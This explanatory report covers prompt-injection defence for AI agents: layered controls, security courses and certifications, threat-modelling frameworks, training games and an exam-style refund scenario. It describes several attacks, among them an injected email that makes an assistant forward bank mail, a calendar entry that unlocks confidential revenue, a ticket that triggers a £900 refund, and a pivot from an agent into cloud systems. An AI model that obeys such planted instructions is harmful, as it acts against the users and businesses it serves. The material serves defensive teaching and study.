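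OpenAI's Safe Url follows this principle. It is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task. OpenAI says such cases are rare, which should help users take the confirmation requests seriously. It hasn't published how often users approve a transfer they should have refused.

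Software can also remove some of these decisions for the user. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents that automatically open only web addresses that are already in a public index. If an attacker makes an agent put stolen data in an address, that new address won't be in the index, so the agent won't open it. The same rule also blocks private links that the user might want to open.

### Resisting or containing

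OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted by Invicti, advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They should instead assume that the model will be deceived, and build the system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and they point out that over a decade of research has failed to stop altered images from deceiving image classifiers.

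Model developers put more emphasis on progress. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because its safety training makes the model refuse. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do. Anthropic has repeatedly reported lower attack success rates for its own models. Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at a university, also think their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure.

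But the developers don't claim that resistance is enough. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI's 2026 guidance recommends limiting the effects of a successful attack, much as OWASP does. OpenAI also uses the attacks it discovers to improve the monitoring and other protections around the model, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. Anthropic protects its coding agent with both a resistant model and an automated check on each action. Chen and colleagues want several layers of defence, partly because sandboxes fail too.

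The main disagreement is over how much authority an agent should have if attacks on it rarely succeed. Where losses could be severe, OWASP has the better argument, because only limits on what an agent can do reduce the damage from a successful attack. If an agent can empty a company's bank account, even one success in 100,000 attempts may be too many, and a new attack could suddenly raise that rate.

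Limits on what an agent can do are much weaker against harm that looks like the agent's normal work. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to diagnose a patient, and the injected instruction was to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Permissions and sandboxes can't block this, because a medical agent has to be able to write diagnoses. The model trained with SecPO gave the correct diagnosis, while the model trained with Meta-SecAlign followed the injection. An agent that summarises, ranks or advises depends heavily on the model's resistance to injection, because the harm would be in the text it is meant to produce.

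Better evidence on how the layers work together would settle much of this dispute. Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks and 5% of attacks succeed against the model. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that succeeds against the model also gets past the filter, the figure is 5% and the filter adds no protection. An attacker who can test against both will look for attacks that beat both, so multiplying published rates won't give a reliable measure of the combined protection.

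A useful experiment would take one agent and turn each defence on and off, alone and in combination, against attackers who know which ones they face. It would measure the money or data lost and the legitimate tasks completed, as well as the number of successful attacks. Anthropic's system cards come closest, because they give results with and without safeguards. But they report results for the safeguards only as a group, so a developer can't tell which ones reduced successful attacks.

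The automated part of this experiment is now fairly cheap to run. Chen and colleagues have released an adaptive attack program that can make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200. Approval is harder to study because the participants should be doing their own work, with occasional planted requests that they ought to refuse. Companies would also need to publish how many real attacks their agents receive and what the successful ones cost. If serious attempts are rare and losses small, a resistant model and a few sensible permissions may be enough for most agents, and it would be hard to justify losing the tasks that an agent can't complete under CaMeL.

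## What professional courses and certifications teach about prompt injection

Software can enforce limits on an agent, but people have to choose those limits, test them, and notice when they fail. This takes four kinds of competence, and someone can have one without the others.

| Competence | What it would mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Recognising an attack | Working out from the logs that the stranger's paragraph made the assistant forward the bank's message, and suggesting how to prevent a repeat |
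| Carrying out an attack in an authorised test | Writing an email that makes the assistant forward mail, with its owner's permission, and reporting how it worked |
| Designing an agent that withstands attacks | Building the assistant so that it can't send mail while it is summarising |
| Governing the risk | Deciding who may connect the assistant to company mail and who is responsible for a loss |

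A course's title seldom shows which of these it teaches. Its syllabus and exam objectives are a better guide, although they list what the provider intends to teach, which may not match what people learn.

### Recognising an attack

SecAI+ mainly tests recognition. CompTIA, which runs certification exams for IT workers, launched it on 17 February 2026. According to CompTIA's *SecAI+*, candidates have 60 minutes to answer up to 60 questions, some multiple-choice and others requiring them to perform a task. The pass mark is 600 on a scale from 100 to 900. CompTIA recommends three to four years in IT and at least two years of hands-on security work.

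Prompt injection comes under "Securing AI Systems", which makes up 40% of the exam. For objective 2.6, CompTIA (2025) expects candidates to analyse the evidence of an attack and suggest compensating controls. These controls reduce a risk when the ideal fix isn't available, so they suit prompt injection well.

CompTIA lists eight of these controls: prompt firewalls (filters on the text going into or out of a model), model guardrails, access controls, data integrity controls, encryption, prompt templates, rate limiting and least privilege. A candidate has to choose the ones that fit the attack. In the inbox example, least privilege would have prevented the theft, because an assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it. Encryption wouldn't have helped, because the assistant has to read the bank's message in decrypted form. Rate limiting wouldn't have helped either,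 because the stranger needed only one email sent.

Objective 2.6 covers 21 attacks and weaknesses, including prompt injection, jailbreaking, model theft and excessive agency. CompTIA's objectives don't give the number of questions for each objective. If "Securing AI Systems" divides its share of the exam evenly among its six objectives, about four of the 60 questions would cover 2.6, and a candidate could pass without answering any on prompt injection. The objectives don't distinguish direct injection from indirect, though CompTIA notes that its lists aren't exhaustive.

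People new to AI security can get much more practice from *SEC411*, a course from the security training company SANS. It takes three days with an instructor or 24 hours alone. It has no formal prerequisites, though SANS aims it at people who already work in security. Prompt injection, RAG and MCP each have their own lab. The incident response section covers four ways hostile text reaches a model: direct prompts, document stores, tools and the agent's memory. An investigator who knows only about direct prompts would probably miss the cause of the theft from the inbox. SANS lists no certification exam for the course.

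### Carrying out an attack

The programmes with the most material on prompt injection are mainly for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission and report the weaknesses they find.

SANS's *SEC536* takes three days, or 18 hours of self-paced study, and includes 15 full labs. Students need to know the basics of application security and be comfortable with HTTP APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data over the web, but they don't need a background in AI. The first section explains how a model processes text and why it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It then covers direct and indirect injection, the lethal trifecta, and the poisoning of memory and document stores. The third section returns to injection in attacks on single agents, groups of agents and MCP servers.

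The matching exam is the GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) from GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS. One of its seven objectives covers direct attacks, another covers indirect attacks, and a third covers agents, MCP servers and the trust between systems. Candidates attack realistic systems in virtual machines as well as answer questions. People can buy the exam only with the course until general sales begin on 9 February 2027.

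OffSec's *AI-300* takes much longer, with 50 to 100 hours of material, and prices start at $1,749. OffSec, known for long practical exams, launched it on 31 March 2026 for experienced security staff who have basic familiarity with AI systems.

At least four of the eleven modules in OffSec's syllabus cover prompt injection or closely related attacks, although the syllabus doesn't use the term. Students manipulate agents through the agents' instructions, memory and tools. They exploit the trust between agents by altering messages and impersonating agents. They also poison the document stores that RAG systems search, and abuse MCP and other software that connects agents to tools. The module on multi-agent systems is relevant to thefts such as the one from Grok's wallet, in which one agent acted on another's post.

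The OffSec exam simulates an attack on a company's network. Candidates have 24 hours to break in and another 24 to submit a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every step. They may use any notes and tools, and OffSec encourages them to use AI throughout.

OffSec's point values imply that five of the machines have AI weaknesses and are worth 15 points each. Two ordinary machines are worth 10 points each, and the server that controls the network is worth 5. Since the pass mark is 75 out of 100, a candidate must break into at least four of the five AI machines. Those machines may not test much prompt injection, because the course also teaches attacks on model files, embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and the servers that run models. Anyone who passes gets both OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which expires after three years unless the holder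 renews it.

AIRTP+ comes closest to being a qualification in prompt injection itself. The course takes about 25 hours and requires only basic familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT, according to Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification*. Its main instructor, Sander Schulhoff, created HackAPrompt, a competition in which people try to make models disobey their instructions. He also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study in which adaptive attacks beat most of the defences tested.

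The first part of the course explains how prompt injection differs from jailbreaking. The second teaches attack techniques from the competition, and the third examines defences. The course has no separate notes on indirect injection until the fourth part, which also covers automated attacks and the problems with attack success rates. Learners who mainly want to protect agents have to wait for the material they need most. The 24-hour, open-note exam has 40 questions and two live challenges. The certificate is valid for two years.

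Hack The Box, a platform for practising security skills, devotes less of its course to prompt injection. It developed the course, *AI Red Teamer*, with Google, and the course follows Google's Secure AI Framework (Hack The Box, 2025). The course has 12 modules, and the one on prompt injection contains 12 of the 230 sections, or about 5%. Much of the rest covers machine learning more broadly, including how to alter images to deceive a classifier. The prompt injection module covers direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and mitigations (vautia, *Prompt Injection Attacks*). Learners should first complete three modules on AI and AI red teaming.

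The exam for this course is the Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE). Candidates have seven days to assess the AI systems of a simulated company, according to Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). Prompt injection is one of the subjects, along with data poisoning, privacy and defence.

EC-Council, which also runs the Certified Ethical Hacker exam, covers a similarly wide range in *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (2026), or COASP, a five-day course of ten modules. The fourth module covers prompt injection and jailbreaking, and the seventh covers agents and excessive agency. The exam has 70 questions, some of them practical, and lasts six hours. EC-Council's brochure asks for three years of cybersecurity experience, but its *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* page accepts two years or attendance at an official course.

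Some providers offer smaller commitments. TryHackMe, another practice platform, has an exam called AI1. Candidates get 48 hours, but most should need only six to eight, according to BigFawn's *AI1 Exam Guide*. One of the exam's four parts covers prompt injection and jailbreaking, and another covers poisoned data in RAG systems. TryHackMe's *AI1 Training Content* covers direct and indirect injection. PentesterLab's *AI Security* has 58 exercises, including instructions hidden in PDFs and audio, and attacks that trick an agent into accessing a database or running commands.

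Providers also advertise these courses as a way into well-paid work. An older sales page for Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass* gives the median total pay as nearly $178,000, citing "industry data". SANS tells prospective students that qualified people are scarce and that SEC536 will put them at the front of the field. These are marketing claims, and even if the salary figure is right, it describes people who already have the jobs, many of whom probably had years of other experience. It doesn't show that a certificate would help anyone get such a job.

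### Designing an agent that withstands attacks

SANS's *SEC545* is for people who build and protect AI applications. It takes five days, or 30 hours of self-paced study, and includes 20 labs. SANS rates it as advanced. Students should already be familiar with Linux, version control, software containers and Amazon's cloud services.

The first section covers prompt injection and ways to protect secrets from a manipulated model. The second introduces agents and includes a lab on how an injection into a group of agents can lead an attacker towards the company's cloud systems. The third covers MCP, including how servers check who is calling and what that caller may do. The fourth teaches how to protect the pipeline a company uses to train and deploy its models, and ends with threat modelling. The fifth covers using AI to investigate incidents and ends with a capture-the-flag exercise.

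Much of SEC545 therefore deals with other threats, such as a model file that contains malicious code. This breadth is useful, because an engineer who knows only how to filter prompts may overlook a cloud credential that the agent can read. But the published syllabus doesn't mention any of the designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's planning, such as the dual-model pattern or CaMeL, though an instructor might still discuss them.

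The matching exam is GIAC AI Platform Security (GAIPS), which tests the ability to audit and secure applications built on language models. GIAC scheduled general sales to begin on 28 July 2026. The trial version lasted two hours and combined multiple-choice questions with practical tasks, according to GIAC's *GAIPS Beta FAQs*. Candidates took it under supervision but could consult their own materials. The certification is valid for four years.

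SANS advertises the GAIPS certification as proof that someone can secure applications against prompt injection, but none of the eight objectives it lists has prompt injection in its title. The closest is "Agentic Systems and AI Integrations". An employer can't tell from the objectives how much of the exam tests this skill.

The attack courses also teach some defence. SEC536 links each attack to the design choices and controls that would have stopped it. COASP covers filtering and sandboxing. Hack The Box has a full module on defence, but its summary mentions only training methods and guardrails, which make an attack less likely to succeed. AIRTP+ likewise concentrates on prompts, safety training and detection models. Someone could learn a lot from either course about making a model more resistant to injection and still not know how to set up an agent so that a successful injection does little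 damage.

### Governing the risk

A security manager may have to decide whether a supplier's agent can read customer records, even if they may never write a prompt injection themselves. ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information systems, offers the Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certification for this kind of work. According to *Secure the Potential of Enterprise AI* (2025), ISACA restricts it to people who already hold one of two established security certifications, CISM or CISSP. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours.

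The outline in Applied Technology Academy's *ISACA Advanced in AI Security Management* (2025) has three parts, covering governance, risk, and security controls. Prompt injection would fit most naturally under "AI Threat and Vulnerability Management", in the part on risk, but the outline doesn't name the attack. ISACA's *How AAISM Can Differentiate Information Security Managers* argues that a professional might learn on the job how to respond to a prompt injection attack and still lack a broader understanding of AI security.

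A manager who knows how EchoLeak worked may still not know which of the company's other products search a mailbox, or who has the authority to turn them off. But a manager who doesn't understand the attack can't judge whether a supplier's safeguards address it. Preparation slides from ISACA (2026) supply some detail about attacks by linking to accounts of EchoLeak and of attacks on Salesforce's agent and Slack. They also link to material on design patterns against prompt injection.

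ISACA has a separate AI certification for auditors, who check whether an organisation follows its own rules. It uses the same exam format and also requires an existing professional qualification. ISACA (2025) gives 46% of the exam to AI operations, 33% to governance and risk, and 21% to auditing tools and techniques.

ISC2, the association behind CISSP, has instead added AI to all nine of its existing exams. In its April guidance on the CISSP, ISC2 (2026) puts prompt injection under security architecture and recommends "robust input-validation mechanisms" against it. The guidance covers least privilege for AI agents, one of the best ways to limit the damage from prompt injection, in a separate part on identity and access.

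The same guidance does not mention prompt injection in its description of Certified in Cybersecurity, ISC2's entry-level exam, but it says candidates should check that automated systems have only the permissions they need. ISC2 (2026) expanded the guidance on this exam in September to show how the exam relates to AI security work.

### What the US workforce framework expects

The NICE Framework is the US government's common vocabulary for cybersecurity work. Its work roles describe the tasks that belong to a job. Its competency areas are groups of knowledge and skills that people can apply in several jobs (NIST, 2024). NIST developed a competency area for AI security with help from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

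CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes version 2.0.0 of the framework online. It defines this competency area as three abilities: securing AI against cyberattacks, making sure it is "adequately contained where it is used", and reducing the threat from AI that has malicious intent or malicious users. Prompt injection involves the first two, since someone might stop hostile text from reaching the email assistant or restrict what the assistant can do after reading it.

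The definition doesn't mention prompt injection or specify how much an individual needs to know. During the public comment period on the proposal, NIST said that the competency area would contain broad, basic knowledge and skills, and that the work roles might need changes later. An employer who wants someone to test agents for indirect injection should therefore say so in the job description instead of relying on the framework's label.

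Providers use workforce frameworks to show employers which roles a course suits. CISA lists an instructor-led version of Learn Prompting's course in its training catalogue and links it to the NICE Framework. According to the catalogue, the course covers attacks and defences and includes a final project in which learners protect a chatbot or an application of their own. EC-Council maps its labs to the Defense Department's workforce framework, which includes a role for specialists who test and evaluate AI.

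### Threat modelling with MITRE ATLAS and MAESTRO

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they could do it, and what they would gain, preferably before the system goes into use. Several programmes teach this with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). It appears in SEC411, SEC536, COASP, AI1 and CompTIA's SecAI+.

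COASP's list of ATLAS techniques includes three that a student could use to describe EchoLeak. The attacker wrote an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve ("Retrieval Content Crafting"). The email contained instructions that the model followed ("LLM Prompt Injection"), and the model revealed confidential information ("LLM Data Leakage"). Like the promptware kill chain, this breakdown shows a student several points at which a defender could have stopped the attack. Shared names also make incidents at different companies easier to compare.

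A catalogue is less helpful for working out which attacks matter to a particular agent. MAESTRO, which Ken Huang and the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, starts from the system instead. It divides a system of AI agents into seven layers, and the analyst looks for threats within each layer and between them. SEC545 includes an exercise with it. For the email assistant, a student might ask questions like these:

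| MAESTRO layer | A question about the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | How often does the model follow instructions in an email? |
| Data operations | Can a stranger's email end up in the assistant's memory? |
| Agent frameworks | Does any software check the recipient before the assistant sends mail? |
| Deployment and infrastructure | What other systems and credentials can the assistant reach? |
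| Evaluation and observability | Would the logs show that the assistant forwarded the bank's message? |
| Security and compliance | Who approved the assistant's permissions? |
| Agent ecosystem | Will other people's agents act on the mail it sends? |

The theft from the inbox crosses several layers, including the data, the model and the agent's software. A different team may be responsible for each layer, and each team may reasonably think its own part is working. MAESTRO is useful in teaching mainly because students have to follow the attack from one layer to the next. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, so students still need to estimate the blast radius.

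A student can use the two frameworks together, MAESTRO to find where hostile text could do harm and ATLAS to see which known attacks could exploit those places. SEC545 also teaches OWASP's classification of threats to agents, and most of the attack courses use at least one of OWASP's Top 10 lists.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem, and proposes Cisco's own unified framework. The criticism seems right, but students probably gain more from learning to trace one attack through an agent than from memorising the categories of another framework.

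### How the programmes frame the problem

In its SEC536 course, SANS says bluntly that "Alignment is not a control; it is a probability adjustment". SANS means that safety training makes some responses less likely but doesn't rule them out. A permission check in ordinary software, by contrast, doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

This is good advice for deciding how much authority to give an agent, and it agrees with OWASP's advice to assume that the model will be deceived. Taken literally, though, it goes too far, because security teams use many controls that only work some of the time, such as spam filters and staff training. Training a model to resist injection can also make a large difference, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests, and it may be the main protection when the harm would be in the text the agent is supposed to write.

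An introductory exercise in SEC411 describes system prompts as a security boundary, although students override one in a later lab. Someone who took both SANS courses could be confused about how far to trust a system prompt. Learn Prompting is clearer and teaches that defences written into prompts aren't enough on their own.

ISC2's emphasis on input validation resembles older advice about web applications. Validation works well when valid input has a predictable form, such as a date or an order number. But an email can contain almost any words, and a stranger's request can look much like a colleague's. Emphasizing validation treats prompt injection like SQL injection, a comparison that David C warned is misleading. ISC2's advice on least privilege for agents is a better guide to limiting the damage.

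The programmes also disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Learn Prompting teaches the two as distinct, while vautia treats jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. CompTIA lists them separately, and EC-Council teaches them in the same module. A course called "prompt injection" could consist largely of persuading a chatbot to break its rules, so people who want to protect agents may want to check that it covers indirect injection.

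Some providers present prompt injection as something that serious testers should look beyond. The first point in the description of Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, a course taught by Microsoft, is that red teaming involves much more than prompt injection. Hack The Box promises that COAE "goes beyond prompt injection tricks". This makes sense for AI systems in general, which also face model theft, poisoned training data and ordinary software bugs, but it can give the wrong impression about agents, because an injection is often how an attacker gets to use an agent's permissions. OffSec's approach fits agents better in this respect, because it teaches attacks on the model as a step towards the systems around it.

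### The programmes compared

| Programme | Main competence | Length of course | Expected background | Exam | Where prompt injection appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ | Recognising | Optional course of 30–60 hours | 3–4 years in IT, at least 2 in security (recommended) | Up to 60 questions, some practical; 60 minutes | Objective 2.6, among 21 attacks and weaknesses |
| SEC411 | Recognising, with some design | 3 days or 24 hours | None required | None listed | Its own lab, plus labs on RAG and MCP |
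| SEC536 with GAIPT | Attacking | 3 days or 18 hours | Web interfaces and application security | Practical tasks in virtual machines | Two of seven exam objectives, and part of a third |
| AI-300 with OSAI+ | Attacking | 50–100 hours | Solid security skills, basic knowledge of AI | 24-hour practical, then 24 hours for a report | Modules on agents, multi-agent systems, RAG and MCP |
| AIRTP+ | Attacking, with some design | About 25 hours | Basic use of AI tools | 40 questions and two live challenges; 24 hours | Throughout; indirect injection in the last part |
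| AI Red Teamer with COAE | Attacking, with some design | 12 modules | Three introductory modules before the one on injection | 7-day practical | One module of 12 |
| COASP | Attacking, with some design | 5 days | 2 years in security or official training; the brochure says 3 years | 70 questions, some practical; 6 hours | Module 4, with agents in module 7 |
| AI1 | Attacking, with threat modelling | Self-paced | Not specified | 13 practical scenarios; 48 hours | One of four exam sections |
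| SEC545 with GAIPS | Designing | 5 days or 30 hours | Linux, containers and cloud services | Questions and practical tasks; 2 hours in the trial version | First section, then labs on agents and MCP |
| AAISM | Governing | Self-study or optional course | CISM or CISSP | 90 multiple-choice questions; 2.5 hours | Not named in the outline; fits under threat management |

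## How labs and exam scenarios train people to handle prompt injection

Whether the bank's message is at risk depends on which mail the assistant reads, which tools it has, and whether any software checks the recipient before a message goes out. A tester can't judge that risk from the stranger's email and the assistant's system prompt alone. Trainers therefore teach largely through scenarios in which learners work with a whole system. They trace where text comes from, what each component may do, and where the text crosses a trust boundary (a point where material from a less trusted source reaches a component with more authority).

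Running through a list of known attacks is inadequate because it can miss variations of them. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) describes a team that tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks before launch. Two days after launch, a user got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt by using a variation the team hadn't tested. Nothing crashed and no error appeared, so a tester who looked only for those signs would have recorded a pass.

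### From guided labs to day-long exams

In a guided lab, learners follow written instructions through an attack. TryHackMe's *Prompt Injection*, a typical example, takes about an hour. Learners can concentrate on how the attack works, but they already know which flaw they are looking for. Repeating a lab can help with this, and SANS lets SEC536 students keep a virtual machine with all the course's labs and harder versions to try later.

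Live demonstrations reach far more people but give them less practice. TryHackMe's free online session, *Prompt Injection in 30 Minutes*, has 6,587 listed attendees. The four-hour follow-up, which included two practical exercises, was for a group of 45.

Learners have more to work out with a deliberately vulnerable agent. FinBot, which OWASP formally introduced in April 2026, simulates a platform where AI agents register suppliers, check for fraud, process invoices and send messages. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026), a malicious supplier's data can flow into the administrators' AI workflows, and into other customers' areas through shared context. Learners can also set up the agents' MCP servers and watch how an altered tool description influences the agents. In both attacks, the harmful text enters in one place and takes effect in another, so studying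 a single chat wouldn't explain either one.

FinBot is also a capture-the-flag game. In these games, the organiser hides a piece of text, the flag, and learners submit it to prove that their attack worked. Software can mark any number of answers this way, but a flag shows only that someone broke in. The AI1 exam also covers defence. TryHackMe's *Become the AI security hire every org needs* describes 13 scenarios in which candidates both attack and defend AI systems.

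Day-long practical exams such as AIRTP+ can test how people work as well as what they know. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming, Prompt Hacking, & AI Security Masterclass* teaches learners to distinguish a reproducible failure from a single unexpected response, and to explain what further testing would show. A candidate with 24 hours has time to repeat an attack and discard it if the result was a one-off, while someone taking CompTIA's exam has about a minute per question.

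### A SANS lab from start to finish

Lab 2.2 of SEC545, "Pivoting from LLMs", starts with prompt injection in a multi-agent application and moves towards infrastructure on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Pivoting means using one compromised system to reach another.

SANS gives students temporary AWS accounts a day before the course. In the setup lab, they configure their credentials and deploy the systems they will be working on, so they see the parts of the system before they attack it. The next lab introduces prompt injection and ways to protect secrets. Students then reach Lab 2.2, where the injection is only the beginning. In general, a pivot of this kind has four stages:

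1. The attacker's text reaches one of the agents.
2. That agent calls a tool, or asks another agent to call it. The second agent accepts the request because it comes from inside the application.
3. The tool runs on a machine or service that has its own AWS permissions.
4. The attacker uses those permissions to reach data or services outside the application.

A different control could stop the attack at each stage. The model could resist the injection, software could restrict the requests one agent can send another, the tool could run without access to the machine's credentials, and the AWS permissions could cover only one narrow task. Someone trained only to rewrite system prompts would miss three of these. "A single injection inherits every capability the agent holds," according to the SANS outline for SEC536.

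Later in SEC545, students take the defender's role. In Lab 5.1, they use an AI tool to help investigate a simulated cloud compromise by reviewing logs, building a timeline and assessing the impact. The closing capture-the-flag exercise has six questions about finding exposed data. SANS's overview says students will also fix vulnerabilities in this exercise, but the description of the questions mentions only finding the data.

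### Games that produced research data

HackAPrompt, a public competition held in 2023, gave more than 2,800 people the same ten challenges. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes each challenge as a prompt for an ordinary task, such as translation, with a gap for the participant's text. Participants had to make one of three models output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The phrase was harmless and easy for software to recognise, so the organisers could score attacks automatically without encouraging dangerous output.

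An entry of *n* tokens against a challenge of difficulty *d* scored *d* × (10,000 − *n*) points, or twice that if it worked on ChatGPT. The organisers wanted to reward short attacks, but length affected the score far less than difficulty and the choice of model did. Cutting an entry from 500 tokens to 100 raised its score by about 4%.

The organisers had followed the best practices of the time and believed their prompts were robust. Within days, participants solved nine of the ten challenges, including some that blocked particular words. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

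The HackAPrompt competition produced more than 600,000 prompts in two datasets. In the practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts worked. In the formal submissions, 83.2% of 41,596 prompts worked, presumably because participants mostly submitted attacks they had already tested. The submissions alone would therefore give a greatly inflated estimate of how often a typical attempt succeeded. The competition taught only part of the subject, since the models had no tools and a successful attack changed nothing outside the game.

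Tensor Trust, an online game, made players defend as well as attack (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). Each player protected a simulated bank account with instructions to a model, which had to answer "access granted" when someone entered the correct code. Other players tried to get the same answer by prompt injection, and a successful attacker took some of the money. Without this requirement to accept the correct code, a player could have won by making the model refuse everyone, which would be useless in a real application.

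Toyer and colleagues released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences, and used this data to build two benchmarks. One has 775 examples of attacks that make a model grant access without the correct code, and the other has 569 examples of attacks that make it reveal the code. They kept only examples that worked on at least two of three models, to exclude attacks that exploited one model's quirks. Both benchmarks measure whether a model still accepts the correct code.

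Tensor Trust also shows how people respond to being attacked, because players could read every attack against their own accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 records from the game. Owners returned within a week after only 27% of breaches. When they did, 78% put a changed defence in place, 42% tested the same kind of attack on their own defence, and 45% used it against someone else.

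Most of the changes (91%) were new instructions to the model. Similar attacks succeeded against the players who changed their defences 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards, while the rate against other players stayed at about 25%. Those figures pool different sets of breaches, but in the 203 breaches that allowed a direct comparison, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more for players who had changed their defences than for others. Rewriting the instructions helped, but it left many accounts open to the same kind of attack. Of the players who both tested the attack on themselves and changed their defence, only 24% tested before making the change.

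Reusing an attack was a legitimate move in the game, so the 45% figure doesn't show that training turns people into criminals. Most reuse also came from players who were already attacking others. Of the 3,244 players who attacked someone, only six made their first attack with a text they had received.

### The car and the calendar

In August 2026, Max Robertson, who leads TryHackMe's AI security team, demonstrated direct and indirect injection in training exercises. *AI Attacks Are Evolving* (Underhill, 2026) presents the recording of his demonstration.

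In the direct attack, Robertson tried to buy a car for $1 from a simulated sales assistant. The assistant refused, which Robertson attributed to a pricing rule in its system prompt. Robertson then sent a message that redefined what counted as a reasonable price, and the assistant agreed to the sale. Robertson noted that such simple attacks no longer work on major chatbots, but that many websites still use older models.

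The indirect attack targeted a calendar assistant instructed to keep a branch's sales figures confidential. Robertson claimed in a new calendar entry that the restriction no longer applied, then posed as an ordinary user and asked what was on the calendar for Friday. The assistant read the entry and revealed the weekly revenue.

In both exercises, the only barrier was an instruction to the model, a fault that a learner could miss by concentrating on the attacker's wording. Ordinary software could have rejected a $1 sale whatever the assistant agreed to, and an assistant with no access to the sales figures couldn't have revealed them. The calendar demonstration showed the figure only to the person who asked. To steal it from someone else, an attacker would have needed a way to receive it, and learners should look for such a route in any scenario about data theft.

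### An exam-style scenario

An online shop's agent reads customer tickets and can issue refunds through a tool that accepts any amount. One ticket reports a late parcel and also contains an instruction to refund £900. The agent issues the refund, although the shop's policy doesn't allow it. Which of these changes would best protect the shop?

- **A.** A firmer system prompt that tells the agent to ignore instructions in tickets
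- **B.** A filter that blocks tickets containing suspicious keywords
- **C.** A newer model that is more resistant to prompt injection
- **D.** A £50 refund limit enforced in code, with a person's approval for anything above it

The best answer is D. Customers can ask for refunds but shouldn't decide whether they get them. A, B and C all try to stop the ticket from influencing that decision, and if they fail, the tool will still pay any amount. With D, even a completely deceived agent can pay at most £50 per refund without someone else's approval.

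To illustrate with invented figures, suppose attackers send 200 tickets asking for £900 each, and 1% succeed. Suppose also that a firmer prompt or a filter would halve that rate, and a newer model would cut it to a tenth. Under D, assume the attackers switch to asking for £50 and staff reject false claims for larger amounts.

| Response | Expected number of successes | Expected loss | Loss if every ticket succeeded |
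|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | £1,800 | £180,000 |
| A. Firmer system prompt | 1 | £900 | £180,000 |
| B. Keyword filter | 1 | £900 | £180,000 |
| C. Newer model | 0.2 | £180 | £180,000 |
| D. Limit in code, with approval above it | 2 | £100 | £10,000 |

A good enough model could reduce the expected loss more than the £50 limit does. If it cut successful attacks by 99%, the expected loss would be £18. But the shop can't be sure that the next attack will fail as often as the last, whereas the £50 limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

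The other responses are still useful. A clear system prompt takes almost no effort to write and helps the agent apply the refund policy to honest customers. A filter can catch crude attacks and alert staff, although one that blocked the word "refund" would stop a large share of honest tickets. A more resistant model would reduce the number of small fraudulent refunds, which the limit allows. It would also help with harms unrelated to refunds, such as a false message to another customer.

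Changing the facts can change the answer. If the ticket asked for other customers' addresses, a refund limit wouldn't help, and the shop should restrict which records the agent can open. If the agent only drafted advice for staff, the harm would be in the text, and C might be the best choice. If most honest refunds were for more than £50, staff would have so many requests to approve that they might stop reading them. The shop would then do better to have code compare each claim with the order and delivery records. If attackers could open hundreds of accounts, the shop would also need a limit on total refunds.

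If D's £50 limit existed only in the system prompt, it would be another version of A. The ticket could also mislead the person approving a refund if they saw only the agent's summary, so the approval screen should show the order and delivery records directly.

### Recording an attack that works only sometimes

If a learner sends the £900 ticket to a test copy of the agent and the attack works once, the result could be a fluke. NCC Group's *non deterministic nature of prompt injection* advises testers to repeat the same input, or slight variations of it, several times and then verify any success, because a model can make things up. For example, the agent might report a refund that it never issued, so the learner should check the payment log.

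Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, may not remove all randomness. Toyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but players still sometimes had to enter a correct access code more than once.

A good report therefore gives a rate. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) recommends recording the input, the model version and settings, the success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a transcript of at least one full success. For the refund agent, the record might look like this:

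| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Test copy of the support agent, with the date, model version, temperature, system prompt and list of tools |
| Input | The full ticket, in a file that only the people fixing the problem can open |
| Result | The agent issued the refund in 3 of 20 runs |
| Comparison | The same ticket without the instruction led to a refund in 0 of 20 runs |
| Evidence | One complete transcript and the matching entry in the payment log |
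| Effect | £900 per success; the tool accepts any amount |

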